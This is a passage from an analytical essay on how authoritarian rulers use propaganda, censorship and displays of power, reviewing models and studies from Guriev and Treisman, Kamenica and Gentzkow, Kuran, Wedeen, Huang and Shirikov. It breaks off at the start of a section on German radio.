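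In their theory, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and everyone prefers a competent one because he brings higher living standards. Ordinary citizens cannot observe his competence, so they infer it from the news and from how well they are living, and they overthrow him if they conclude that he is incompetent. A small "informed elite" knows whether he is competent and could tell the rest. An incompetent ruler therefore has to bribe the elite to stay silent or censor its messages, while his own media blame hard times on outside causes. He pays for all this with money that could have raised living standards.

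The size of the educated elite determines whether informational autocracy works. In a poor country with few educated people, repression often takes fewer resources. In a highly developed one, too many people know the truth for a ruler to silence them all. Informational autocracy is possible in between, if the government can dominate the media. Economic growth makes such a ruler look competent, but it also enlarges the class of people who can see through his propaganda.

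Visible violence is also awkward for rulers because it suggests that something has gone wrong. The murder of Popieluszko set off protests in Poland. In Peru, Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, rejected a suggestion to threaten a television owner with death. Instead, he had the owner stripped of his Peruvian citizenship so that foreign ownership rules would force him out of the business. In Singapore, Lee co-opted newspaper shareholders and let company boards do the censoring.

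To find out whether open violence has declined, Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a non-democracy. More than ten political killings a year occurred under 62% of the leaders who took office in the 1980s, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Better human-rights reporting should have pushed recent figures up, so the true fall may be larger. Official ideologies also became rarer, with 42% of non-democracies having one in 1983 and only about 20% in the 1990s and 2000s. This counts against the view that modern autocrats depend on teaching people an ideology.

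However, the killings data stop in 2015, and a fall in violence does not show what replaced it. Guriev and Treisman also mention the end of the Cold War, the human-rights movement and the needs of an open economy as likely causes of the fall.

Their more direct evidence comes from the Gallup World Poll, which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of more than 120 countries every year from 2006 to 2017. They treated university and college graduates as a rough proxy for the informed elite. Where the press was free, graduates and other citizens gave the same answers about media freedom. As censorship increased, other citizens became more likely than graduates to call their media free, by up to almost 8 percentage points. Graduates also approved of their country's leaders less than other citizens did in autocracies, but more in well-established democracies. Graduates in autocracies were more satisfied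 with their lives than other citizens, so general unhappiness does not explain their lower approval.

This pattern fits the theory, but 8 points is a small gap for a theory in which one group knows the truth and the other does not. A diploma is a crude measure of who is informed, so the real gap may be larger. Graduates may also dislike autocrats because they value free speech more, in which case the gap would reflect preferences rather than knowledge. Fear could produce the same answers, by leading people who are nervous about the interviewer to say both that they approve of the president and that the press is free. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that polling is difficult in unfree countries, but say most experts accept that Putin, Chávez and the Turkish leader Recep Tayyip Erdoğan were genuinely popular for long periods.

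### Persuading people who reason correctly

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that a ruler can sometimes gain by controlling a state broadcaster even when citizens, who presumably know that it works for the state, allow for this. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Persuasion here means influencing what people do by giving them information while their wants stay fixed. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes this from changing their incentives with payments or threats.

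"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers can be applied to a ruler. Suppose citizens think there is a 0.3 chance that he is competent, and they will support him if that chance reaches 0.5. State media always praise a competent ruler. They also praise an incompetent one with probability 3/7, and otherwise report his failures. Citizens know these reporting rules.

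Now picture 100 such rulers. Thirty are competent, and the media praise all of them. Seventy are incompetent, and the media praise 3/7 of those, which is another 30. Praise therefore appears in 60 cases out of 100, and in half of them the ruler is competent. In symbols,

P(competent | praise) = (0.3 × 1)/(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5

A citizen who hears praise should believe there is a 0.5 chance that the ruler is competent, which is just enough for her to support him. In the other 40 cases she hears of his failures, knows he is incompetent and opposes him. Her beliefs are right on average, since a belief of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in 40% averages to the 0.3 she started with. The ruler gains because she would oppose him whether she mildly doubted him or was certain he was incompetent, so his media can concentrate all the bad news in 40 cases and keep her belief in the other 60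 just high enough for her to support him.

| What state media broadcast | How often praise appears | Belief after praise | How often citizens support the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news about the ruler | Never | No praise; belief stays at 0.3 | 0% |
| Honest reports | 30% | 1.0 | 30% |
| Praise for all competent rulers and 3/7 of incompetent ones | 60% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Constant praise | 100% | 0.3 | 0% |

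Slanted media thus double the ruler's support compared with honest media. The citizen gains nothing from following them. She is right about the 30 competent rulers and the 40 exposed as incompetent, but she would also be right 70 times in 100 if she ignored the news and always opposed the ruler.

In the last row, the broadcaster praises every ruler, so its praise is no evidence about this one. Belief stays at 0.3 and nobody supports him. Even slightly too much praise would lose him all his support. At 4/7 instead of 3/7, praise would appear in 70 cases, and belief after it would be 30/70, or about 0.43. A ruler who wanted to persuade careful citizens would therefore let his own television channel report his failures fairly often, but much state television praises the leader every night.

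The model also assumes that the ruler can bind himself. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law obliges the prosecutor to report whatever his investigation finds, but no such law binds a dictator. When the evening news is about to expose him, he has every reason to stop the broadcast. If citizens expect him to do so, they will treat praise as worthless, and the outcome will be the one in the last row of the table, whatever he intended.

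*A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2021) offers a solution in which citizens still reason correctly. It adds outside news, from independent journalists or social media, which the government can partly block. With the same starting numbers, the government's best choice is to block bad news about an incompetent ruler 3/7 of the time. Citizens then hear no bad news in 60 cases out of 100, and its absence raises their belief that the ruler is competent to 0.5. Censorship produces this whole effect, so praise on state television adds nothing, though it does no harm. In the other 40 cases the bad news gets out, and the government falls back on repression. Blocking all bad news would backfire because citizens would then learn nothing from its absence.

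In this model too, the government has to commit openly to a level of censorship. In an extension of the model, informed people censor themselves because the government punishes them when bad news gets out. If this is how such regimes work, the elite in Guriev and Treisman's account may stay quiet largely out of fear, and control of information depends on force from the start. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that Guriev and Treisman assume in their formal theory that a ruler uses either manipulation or repression, although Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union plainly used both. They also suggest that Putin's Russia, apparently an informational autocracy, may have become more repressive as persuasion grew harder, and cite the wide crackdown on opposition figures in 2021, when Putin's popularity was declining.

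Repression can make propaganda more effective. In a model by Gitmez and Sonin (2023), persuasion works better when opponents face harsher punishment, and rulers then use more propaganda. This could happen, for example, if fear lowers the level of belief at which citizens will support the ruler. With the table's numbers, a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would let his media praise him in 75 cases out of 100 and still be believed enough to win their support. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma* (2025) similarly concludes that manipulation through partly competitive elections, which let a ruler learn how much discontent there is, can allow for more repression. Fewer killings therefore do not by themselves show that rulers have replaced force with control of information.

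The constant praise of rulers on state television has simpler possible explanations. Some citizens may take it at face value, or forget over the years how weak it is as evidence. This would be consistent with the idea that state television persuades, but not with the assumption that its audience reasons correctly. The explanation would also need evidence from real audiences. Or rulers may broadcast the praise without expecting anyone to believe it, to show how much they can make people sit through.

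## The view that propaganda displays strength and people only pretend

On this view, the main use of propaganda is to show people how much a ruler controls. When a channel praises a president every night, careful viewers learn that he can fill it with praise and that nobody has managed to stop him, but they learn nothing about his competence. A ruler can stay in power even if hardly anyone believes his officials, as long as people see how much he controls and behave accordingly. A woman at a parade may think he is a fool but cheer because someone might notice if she didn't. The man beside her hears the cheering and concludes that he is alone in his doubts.

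### Praise that nobody believes

Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria from 1970 until his death in 2000. Official rhetoric called him the country's "premier pharmacist" and suggested that he was immortal. In *Ambiguities of Domination*, first published in 1999, the political scientist Lisa Wedeen (2015) asks why a fairly poor state spent so much on claims that few Syrians seemed to believe. She argues that the absurdity helped the regime show its power. A plausible compliment might be sincere, but someone who calls a former air-force officer the nation's best pharmacist almost certainly doesn't mean it, so everyone who hears him learns that the regime can make him say it. A review in *Middle East Quarterly* quotes her conclusion that the regime could compel people "to say the ridiculous and to avow the absurd".

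Wedeen begins her article *Acting "As If"* with a story she heard in Syria. An officer visiting a regiment ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed a ladder of fire to kiss it. Another said he had seen the leader crush the sun and then light up the sky with his own face. Nobody can check a dream, so the officer could test only whether the soldiers would invent something suitable. Wedeen calls this acting "as if" one revered the leader. Each soldier who does it makes it harder for the next to refuse. But Wedeen also found that Syrians used the cult's symbols to undermine the regime.

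Her fieldwork is good evidence that many Syrians saw through the cult, but weaker evidence that the cult kept them obedient, because Syria also had secret police and prisons, and in 1982 the army had killed thousands of people in the city of Hama. Imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s while the cult continued. The cult may have replaced some of the force, but the memory of Hama could also explain why people kept obeying.

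The Czech playwright Václav Havel had described a milder version in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), an essay that dissidents passed around in communist Czechoslovakia. A greengrocer puts a sign from head office saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window, though he has no particular opinion about its message. If he takes it down, he may lose his post as manager, and his children may not get into university. The people who would punish him need not believe the slogan either, since they would be in trouble themselves if they let him off.

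Havel thought the sign really meant "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient". The greengrocer would be ashamed to display that, and Havel thought this was why the regime needs an ideology. A noble slogan lets people obey without admitting why, even to themselves. The greengrocer has at least begun to avoid noticing that he obeys out of fear, unlike the soldiers in Wedeen's story, who presumably knew exactly what they were doing.

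### What people say out of earshot

James Scott argued that this kind of acting is common wherever some people have great power over others. While living in a Malaysian rice-growing village at the end of the 1970s, he found that poor villagers were polite to rich farmers' faces but criticized them as misers in private. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he called what subordinates say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say out of earshot the "hidden transcript". A landlord who hears only the public transcript will think that his tenants respect him, and historians may well think so too, because landlords leave more documents than tenants do.

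Scott used the hidden transcript to argue against both versions of false consciousness. He thought the thick version, sincere belief in the order, was rare, because slaves, serfs and low castes have so often told stories in which the social order is reversed. He made exceptions for young people, who may sincerely accept the rule of elders because they expect to be elders one day, and for people whom the authorities isolate and watch almost constantly, who may have no chance to form a hidden transcript. He found the thin version, mere resignation, more plausible but easily overstated, since peasants who had never known any other order still rebelled.

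The hidden transcript shows that some people were pretending, but not how many. It may also be insincere, since a villager who likes the landlord may keep quiet about it among neighbours who are cursing him.

### Why a display can deter people

*Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), by the political scientist Haifeng Huang, argues that displays can convince people a regime is strong because they are too expensive for a weak one. Suppose that deterring protest is worth $5 million to any ruler. A month of compulsory rallies costs a strong ruler $2 million, but it costs a weak one $8 million because his officials ignore their orders. Only the strong ruler will hold the rallies, so people who see them can infer that he is strong, even if they despise the slogans. If rallies cost the weak ruler only $3 million, he would hold them too, and people could not use them to tell whether a ruler was strong.

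Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university, where courses in political ideology are compulsory. Students who knew the course material better were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. This fits the theory, but the courses may not have made students cautious, since students who were already cautious may study harder for compulsory courses.

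His later work, *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), addresses that problem by randomly assigning people in China to read heavy-handed propaganda. Those who read it thought worse of the regime and were less willing to protest, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). These two results are hard to explain together if propaganda works only by improving people's opinion of the ruler. Huang warned that this may harm the regime later, because the resentment could outlast the fear.

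### Ten citizens

If many people are pretending, a government can look secure until shortly before it falls. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran models how this happens. People in the model care about the rewards and punishments for their public position, and they dislike lying. They ignore the benefits of a change of regime because one person's stand hardly affects whether it happens.

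Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and let S be the share of people she expects to side openly with the opposition. She joins them when

F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward for belonging to the opposition and f is the reward for belonging to the government's side. Each grows as its side grows. N is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. In the simplest case, each reward equals the size of its side and N(x) equals x. The condition then reduces to S ≥ 1 − x, so a woman with a private preference of 0.8 will protest once 20% of people are protesting. If the government adds a punishment of 0.4 for open opposition, her threshold rises to 40%, although her private preference has not changed.

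The idea of a threshold comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), who defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he must see join first. If ten citizens have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, the first protests whatever the others do, which puts 10% of the population on the street. The others all have thresholds of at least 20%, so nobody follows.

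Suppose one of the two citizens at 20% has a bad day at a government office and her threshold falls to 10%. She joins the first protester, which brings the share protesting to 20%. The other citizen at 20% then joins, raising it to 30%, and so on up to the citizen at 80%. Nine people are now protesting, and only the one with a threshold of 100% stays at home.

| Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Protesters |
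|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47% | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46% | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47% | 2 |

In the last row, the same woman has the same bad day, but the next citizen will join only once 30% of the population is protesting, rather than 20%, so the protest stops at two people. No secret police could measure thresholds accurately enough to tell these three societies apart in advance.

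Kuran first presented the paper in March 1988, some twenty months before the Berlin Wall opened. His main examples were the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. In September 1977 a CIA study called Iran an island of stability, and the following spring Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the model to Eastern Europe. He cites a survey from early 1990 in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and 5% said they had expected it. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig had grown from several thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November.

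The protests don't show that nearly all of these people had hated the regime for years, because people sometimes protest against a government they prefer. If each of the ten citizens has a threshold of 1 − x, as in the simplest case, then five preferred the opposition, one was indifferent and four preferred the government. Three of those four ended up protesting, because by then it was riskier to be seen on the losing side. Kuran adds that late joiners will afterwards say they were against the regime all along, so people's recollections are not much better evidence than their actions. Lukes's test of consent, which is to watch what people do when control weakens, would count some of the government's supporters as opponents.

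In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), a self-described amateur critique, the writer Tom Slee doubts the model's assumption that protest gets safer as crowds grow. A government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. People may join large protests because large protests matter more. East Europeans also had a simpler reason to lose their fear in 1989, since Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that Soviet tanks would not come. People who act on that kind of news are responding to what they have learned about the army, not about their neighbours' views.

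Slee's more basic objection is that before an uprising we can't tell whether a nation's people are content or only pretending to be. He also quotes the political scientist Xavier Marquez, who doubts that it makes sense to look for "genuine" support apart from the fear, money and habit that produce obedience. Marquez may be right if we only want to know whether people obey today. But a society of believers should behave differently from one of pretenders once the fear is gone, so it is worth trying to tell them apart beforehand.

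### Asking Russians indirectly

List experiments are an attempt to do that. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) reports list experiments that the political scientists Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin. Their lists named three other politicians, with Putin added for half of the respondents. One version used living party leaders and another used Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin. Putin's estimated support was about 80%, less than ten points below the share who said they supported him when asked directly.

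The method can overstate or understate support. A respondent who supports none of the four politicians reveals that he opposes Putin if he answers "none", so he may say "one" instead, which would overstate Putin's support. The researchers found little sign of this. But people also tend to undercount when a list gets longer, whatever the extra item is. When the researchers tested the method on figures about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie, it still seemed to understate support slightly. Some of the gap for Putin may therefore come from the method rather than from fear.

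The same researchers repeated the exercise several years later and found a much larger gap between the direct answers and the lists. They also found clearer signs that long lists lower the count, and they called their 2023 article a "cautionary note" on using the method to measure popularity in autocracies. So we can't use the later figures to tell how many Russians had begun to pretend. The 2015 result is harder to dismiss, because a method that tends to understate support still found about 80%. Putin was unusually popular then, a year after the annexation of Crimea, but most of his supporters do not seem to have been faking it. That is evidence against any general claim that people under authoritarian rulers only pretend. It is weak evidence about Assad's Syria, where nobody could have run such a survey.

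### Government videos in Turkey

*The Effects of Government Propaganda in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* (2026) reports two online experiments on the deterrent effect of propaganda in Turkey. The researchers preregistered both, recording their predictions before collecting the data. The first experiment had 2,312 respondents and ran in late 2022, when politics was fairly quiet. The second had 3,974 and ran during the heated election campaign of spring 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to watch either a three-minute government video or a slideshow of nature pictures. One video celebrated national unity from Gallipoli to the failed coup of 2016. The other, used only in the second experiment, was a march about old battles and a lost homeland. Both videos emphasized flags and national glory and gave very little information.

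The researchers counted people who said they were unlikely to vote for President Erdoğan as opponents, who made up slightly more than half of each sample. The videos made opponents angrier, by 0.45 to 0.50 standard deviations, and more anxious, by 0.21 to 0.47. Supporters felt a stronger sense of belonging to their society, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

In the first experiment, opponents who saw the video were also less willing to join an anti-government protest, by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a typical opponent from the middle of the group to about the 41st percentile. This effect is close to Huang's result in China, although Turkey has real opposition parties. During the election campaign, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, even though the videos made opponents just as angry and anxious. The researchers suggest that a video is less daunting when the opposition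 is already holding large rallies. Supporters became somewhat more willing to post in favour of the government in the first experiment, but the evidence that they would attend pro-government protests was weaker.

In the first experiment, half of the opponents who had watched the video thought that the government was running the survey, compared with 16% of those who had watched the slideshow. The main result may therefore reflect opponents who were just as willing to protest as before but less willing to say so. The researchers found broadly similar results among people who did and did not suspect the government. A list experiment also gave no sign that opponents were hiding a willingness to protest, but the researchers ran it only in the second experiment, where the videos had no clear deterrent effect to explain. All the answers came within minutes of a single video, and they don't show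 whether anyone later went to a protest.

Opponents who watched the videos felt threatened, as the theory of display predicts. They also felt a stronger sense of belonging, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment, which the theory does not predict. Some of them seem to have responded to the patriotism as well as the threat.

### When pretence becomes belief

People who pretend to believe something may come to believe it, a possibility the argument has so far ignored. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then paid them to tell the next student that it was fun. Students who got one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who got twenty. Festinger's explanation was that twenty dollars is a good enough reason to lie, while people who have lied for one dollar would rather believe that they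 meant it. If he was right, the soldiers in Wedeen's story probably didn't come to believe their own words, because they had a strong reason to say them. Havel's greengrocer, who risks only a worse job and some unpleasantness, would be more likely to come to believe the slogan on his sign.

Psychologists have since had trouble confirming that part of the theory. In 2024 a team of 39 laboratories published a test with nearly 4,900 participants, some of whom wrote essays arguing against their own opinion. Those participants shifted towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but whether they felt free to refuse made no clear difference. This suggests that having an excuse, as the soldiers did, may not do much to stop people from coming to believe what they say. However, writing one essay about a university policy as a student is very different from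 praising a dictator for thirty years while complaining about him at home.

Pretence may also become belief from one generation to the next. Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that when nobody objects in public, people gradually lose the facts and arguments that would support an objection. Parents who despise the president may still praise him at dinner, because their six-year-old might repeat at school what she hears at home. She doesn't know that they are pretending, and unless somebody tells her later, she grows up knowing only the public transcript and not the hidden one.

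Propaganda that persuaded nobody at first could in this way produce sincere supporters twenty years later. Once the pressure ends, people who learned the praise as children should take longer to give it up than their parents, who were only pretending, and some may never do so.

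## The view that audiences are hard to move and choose their own propaganda

Some scholars argue that mass persuasion is usually weak, and that much propaganda succeeds because people want to hear it. The woman at the parade may have liked the president before she ever saw his channel, and she may watch it because it matches her views. That would weaken the explanations that rulers stay in power by shaping wants, controlling news or displaying strength, all of which require the rulers' media to influence her.

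### Limited effects

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, during Franklin Roosevelt's re-election campaign against Wendell Willkie. They wanted to see how newspapers and radio changed votes, but only about 8% of people switched sides. About half had made their choice by May and kept it, and the campaign mostly gave them more reasons for it. People also paid more attention to their own side's speeches and articles.

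In *Personal Influence* (1955), Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz argued that media ideas often reach people in two steps, going first to those who follow the news closely and then from them to their friends and workmates. A factory worker may learn what the president said from a colleague who leaves out the parts he dislikes. Researchers in this tradition concluded that the media reinforce opinions far more often than they change them. Reinforcement can still be valuable to a ruler. The Ohio study couldn't show how many of Roosevelt's supporters would have stopped supporting him without regular reminders of why they liked him.

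In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued from history that rulers do not depend on teaching the poor to accept ruling-class values. They argued that these values mainly hold the ruling class together. Medieval peasants heard services in Latin from badly trained priests and kept many beliefs of their own, while Christian teaching on marriage and inheritance helped noble families keep their estates intact. Factory workers went to work because they needed the wages. By the late twentieth century, schools and television could reach nearly everyone, but the ruling class no longer had one coherent set of ideas to teach.

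This is a serious problem for Althusser, who thought that schools and churches taught workers to accept their place, but less of one for Gramsci, who expected ordinary people's opinions to be a jumble. We also know much less about what medieval peasants thought than about what nobles and priests wrote.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier explains in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) why people might be hard to fool. If speakers had regularly harmed listeners by misleading them, humans would have evolved to stop listening. He argues that people check a message against what they already believe, and accept a surprising claim only if they hear a good argument for it or trust the speaker. The effect of Nazi radio, for example, depended on how antisemitic a district already was. But these checks are only as reliable as those beliefs. In foreign affairs, where Lippmann thought people had little direct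 experience, a viewer can check a report about NATO mostly against earlier reports.

### American campaigns

The best evidence that persuasion is weak comes from American elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies. In most of the new studies, voters first joined an online survey seemingly unrelated to a campaign. Canvassers then tried to persuade some of them on the doorstep and had a placebo conversation with the others. Both groups later reported in the survey whom they supported.

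In the existing studies of campaign contact within two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55 points. When Kalla and Broockman added their own results to earlier ones on phone calls and visits, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 points, still too small to distinguish from zero. Half a point could decide a very close election, but it is far less than campaigns hope for. Fewer studies covered television and online advertising, so the conclusion is less certain for those.

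Campaigns did better in some circumstances. In votes on ballot measures, such as a proposed tax, contact moved 3.2% of voters on average. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassing raised support for a candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, canvassers won over voters in late August, but the effect had vanished by election day. The same canvassing in the autumn had no effect.

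A campaign can also find persuadable voters by running experiments early and concentrating on the kinds of people who respond. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this approach produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polls and intuition. They are cautious about this result because it rests on comparisons without random assignment.

Kalla and Broockman think that by the autumn voters have heard all the arguments they care to remember, and that most of them use the party label to decide how to vote. They reject the idea that rival campaigns cancel each other out, because voters were chosen at random for visits and the other side didn't know who they were, so it could not answer those visits in particular.

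A media monopoly changes some of this, because people hear only the government's case. The government can also repeat a message every night, so it matters less that the effect of each broadcast fades. The American experiments measure what one more message adds to everything a voter has already heard, but the effect of a monopoly is the difference between years of one kind of news and years of another. The monthly interviews in Ohio had the same limitation, since everyone in the county could hear both candidates.

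But a monopoly may not be enough to make persuasion easy. Most of the primaries and ballot measures were also competitive, which is why Kalla and Broockman think the missing party label mattered. A president who has ruled for twenty years is much like a party label, in that most citizens may have made up their minds about him long ago. If so, his television channel may convert his opponents no more easily than a canvasser would.

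### Why Russians watch state television

*Rethinking Propaganda* (Shirikov 2022) argues that Vladimir Putin had wide support from the start of his rule and needed mainly to keep it. State media therefore tell his supporters what they already believe, for example that the West humiliated Russia after the Soviet collapse and that Russia is recovering its greatness. Shirikov calls this "affirmation propaganda". It makes viewers feel better about themselves and their country, so they come to trust state media, which can later use that trust to win acceptance for something new. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, state media presented the war as another fight against Nazis.

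Shirikov tested part of this theory in 2020 with an online quiz in which Russians guessed whether news headlines were true. He advertised it on Facebook as a test of how well they could spot false news, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. His draft analyses 15,637 participants, and in *Propaganda That Sells*, his summary of the published article for The Journal of Politics Blog, he reports that over 22,000 took part. In the draft, Putin's supporters were 11 percentage points more likely than his critics to believe stories that flattered Russia or attacked the West, and 18 points less likely to believe critical stories.

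| Headline | True? | Putin supporters who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| California bans the words "husband" and "wife" | No | 73% |
| The Pope gives Putin a rare peace medal | No | 23% |
| Putin gives himself lifelong immunity from prosecution | Yes | 16% |
| Ukraine's economy grows faster than Russia's | Yes | 14% |

Supporters did not believe everything that flattered Putin. Shirikov thinks they rejected the story about the medal because it had nothing to do with their deeper beliefs, whereas the California story matched what many of them thought about America and gay marriage. But the quiz described the medal as one the Pope awards once in a hundred years, which may simply have sounded made up.

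In an experiment within the quiz, the software showed participants the name and logo of a randomly chosen news outlet above each headline. The label alone had a small effect, making Putin's supporters 2 to 3 points more likely to believe a headline under a state outlet's name than under an independent one's. Shirikov found a similar pattern in a nationally representative survey of 1,608 people.

When the headline was critical of Russia, the state label no longer made strong supporters more likely to believe it. Shirikov admits that this difference is uncertain. If it is real, it helps explain the earlier puzzle of why state media praise the ruler constantly. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, state media have to report some of the ruler's failures or nobody will believe the praise. In Shirikov's account, supporters believe the praise anyway, and reports of failure could make them trust the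 channel less.

Many of these viewers were also aware of the bias. In a third survey, of 2,100 people, 58% of Putin's supporters agreed that the state television station Channel One was not independent of the authorities. Of those, 89% still called its coverage mostly accurate. Almost 60% of his supporters knew of at least one independent outlet, which they could easily have read online.

Blum (2022), in *Choosing Propaganda*, also found that most Russians valued state news even though they knew it was biased. Her three surveys suggest some reasons that have little to do with loyalty. Viewers thought state channels had better access to information, and some distrusted the alternatives. They also found the news interesting, and it made them feel proud and hopeful. She argues that popular propaganda is more useful for persuasion because a government doesn't have to block every other source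 if people choose its own.

In autumn 2023, Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev tried to make Russians more aware of the bias. They describe the experiment in a 2024 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Many of the more than 2,000 participants watched clips from the state channel Rossiya-1 and counted how often it showed Russia, its officials and other countries in a good or bad light. Some also did this for RTVI, a more balanced private channel. Weeks later, 23% of those who had studied both channels said they got news from RTVI, compared with 9% of the other participants. But people who had studied Rossiya-1 also watched it slightly more than before.

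Putin's supporters were as good as his critics at noticing the bias, but only the critics became more interested in RTVI or more worried about the war. This is evidence against the view that people support a ruler because they don't know his media mislead them, but it is not conclusive, because supporters who had begun to doubt the war in 2023 had good reason not to say so in a survey.

These studies show that Putin's supporters trust state media, but not that they trust it because it affirms their beliefs. They already trusted the channels by the time Shirikov studied these supporters, and years of one-sided news could have led them to give the same answers.

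### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

People may also support an unequal order because they want to believe it is fair. The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed this in 1994 as part of system justification theory. Caricati and Owuamalam (2020), who are critics of the theory, explain it in *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged*. People want to think well of themselves and their group, but Jost and Banaji argue that they also have a separate need to defend the society they live in, because a predictable and justified order makes them less anxious.

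A rich man can satisfy all these needs at once, but they conflict for a badly paid cleaner, because believing that pay is fair means believing that she deserves little. Jost and his colleagues later argued that she may resolve this conflict by defending the system, sometimes more strongly than the rich man does. If they were right, a ruler could get his strongest support from the people who gained least, with little help from propaganda.

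Large surveys have mostly failed to find that disadvantaged people see the social system as more legitimate than others do. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used American and international data on 151,794 people. On average, disadvantaged people usually saw the system as less legitimate than others did, or there was practically no difference. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, surveyed 12,788 people in 30 countries and tested whether the effect might depend on any of eight factors, including inequality, civil liberties and self-esteem. People who rated their own status higher saw the system as more legitimate, and no level of any factor reversed this.

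A few surveys partly support Jost's prediction. In New Zealand, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they were no more supportive of the political system as a whole. In general, though, the people who benefit most from a social order believe in it most. This pattern fits Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's argument better than Jost's, and it is also consistent with self-interest.

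The failed tests concern who defends the system most. Many poor people still defend it to some degree, and Caricati and Owuamalam think no special motive is needed to explain this. A poor person may hope that her group will rise, or feel proud of a nation she shares with the rich. She may also compare herself with people who are worse off. Nurses, for example, were more likely to justify the hierarchy in healthcare when they could compare themselves with healthcare assistants.

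People who endorse a system's ideals may not support the system as it exists. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) reports that people endorsed the ideals of the American system more to promote an ideal society than to defend the actual one, and that low-status people were less satisfied with the actual one. A cleaner who tells an interviewer that hard work should pay may be complaining that it doesn't.

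### Where the earlier beliefs came from

The main reply to this view is that earlier schooling and media may have produced the beliefs audiences already hold. Suppose thirty years of lessons and broadcasts have raised the share of citizens who think foreigners are plotting against their country from 30% to 60%. A researcher shows one more broadcast to half of her sample, and the share in that half rises to 62%. She will correctly report an effect of 2 points, but her experiment cannot measure the earlier 30-point rise, because both halves of the sample grew up with the same lessons and broadcasts. To measure it, she would need a comparison group that grew up without them, as in studies that follow the effects of schooling for decades.

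Shirikov offers a partial answer, that propaganda is very unlikely to have created Putin's majority because Putin was already popular in his first years, when the state had relatively weak control of the media. But this concerns Putin's popularity, not the beliefs that his media affirm. Russians who were over 50 when they took the quiz had gone through Soviet schools, and all the participants had lived through two decades of Putin's television.

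Writers on the war in Ukraine disagree about how much that television added to Russians' support for it. A writer in Russia Post rejects the idea that Russians are brainwashed and, while accepting that years of repeated falsehoods played some role, thinks the Kremlin's story worked because it drew on existing resentment and on condescension towards other former Soviet nations. Maxim Alyukov sees a larger role for propaganda, arguing in *Divided Nation* that state media manufactured support for the invasion among significant groups of Russians. Both could be right if state media turned existing resentment into support for the war.

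Earlier teaching probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Soviet schools taught both Marxism-Leninism and pride in the victory of 1945, but television under Putin has drawn far more on the victory than on Marxism-Leninism. Many Russians also had their own reasons for resentment, having lost savings, jobs and a country in the 1990s. Anyone who defends the rejoinder has to explain why some of the old lessons lasted and others didn't.

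## Whether controlled radio and television change minds

To test whether a ruler's broadcasts created people's beliefs or only matched them, researchers need to compare the audience with similar people who could not receive the broadcasts. Few such people exist in present-day Russia, because nearly everyone can watch state television. Radio between the wars is more useful to study because large areas had poor reception, and in Germany control of the stations suddenly passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis.

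### German radio before and after Hitler

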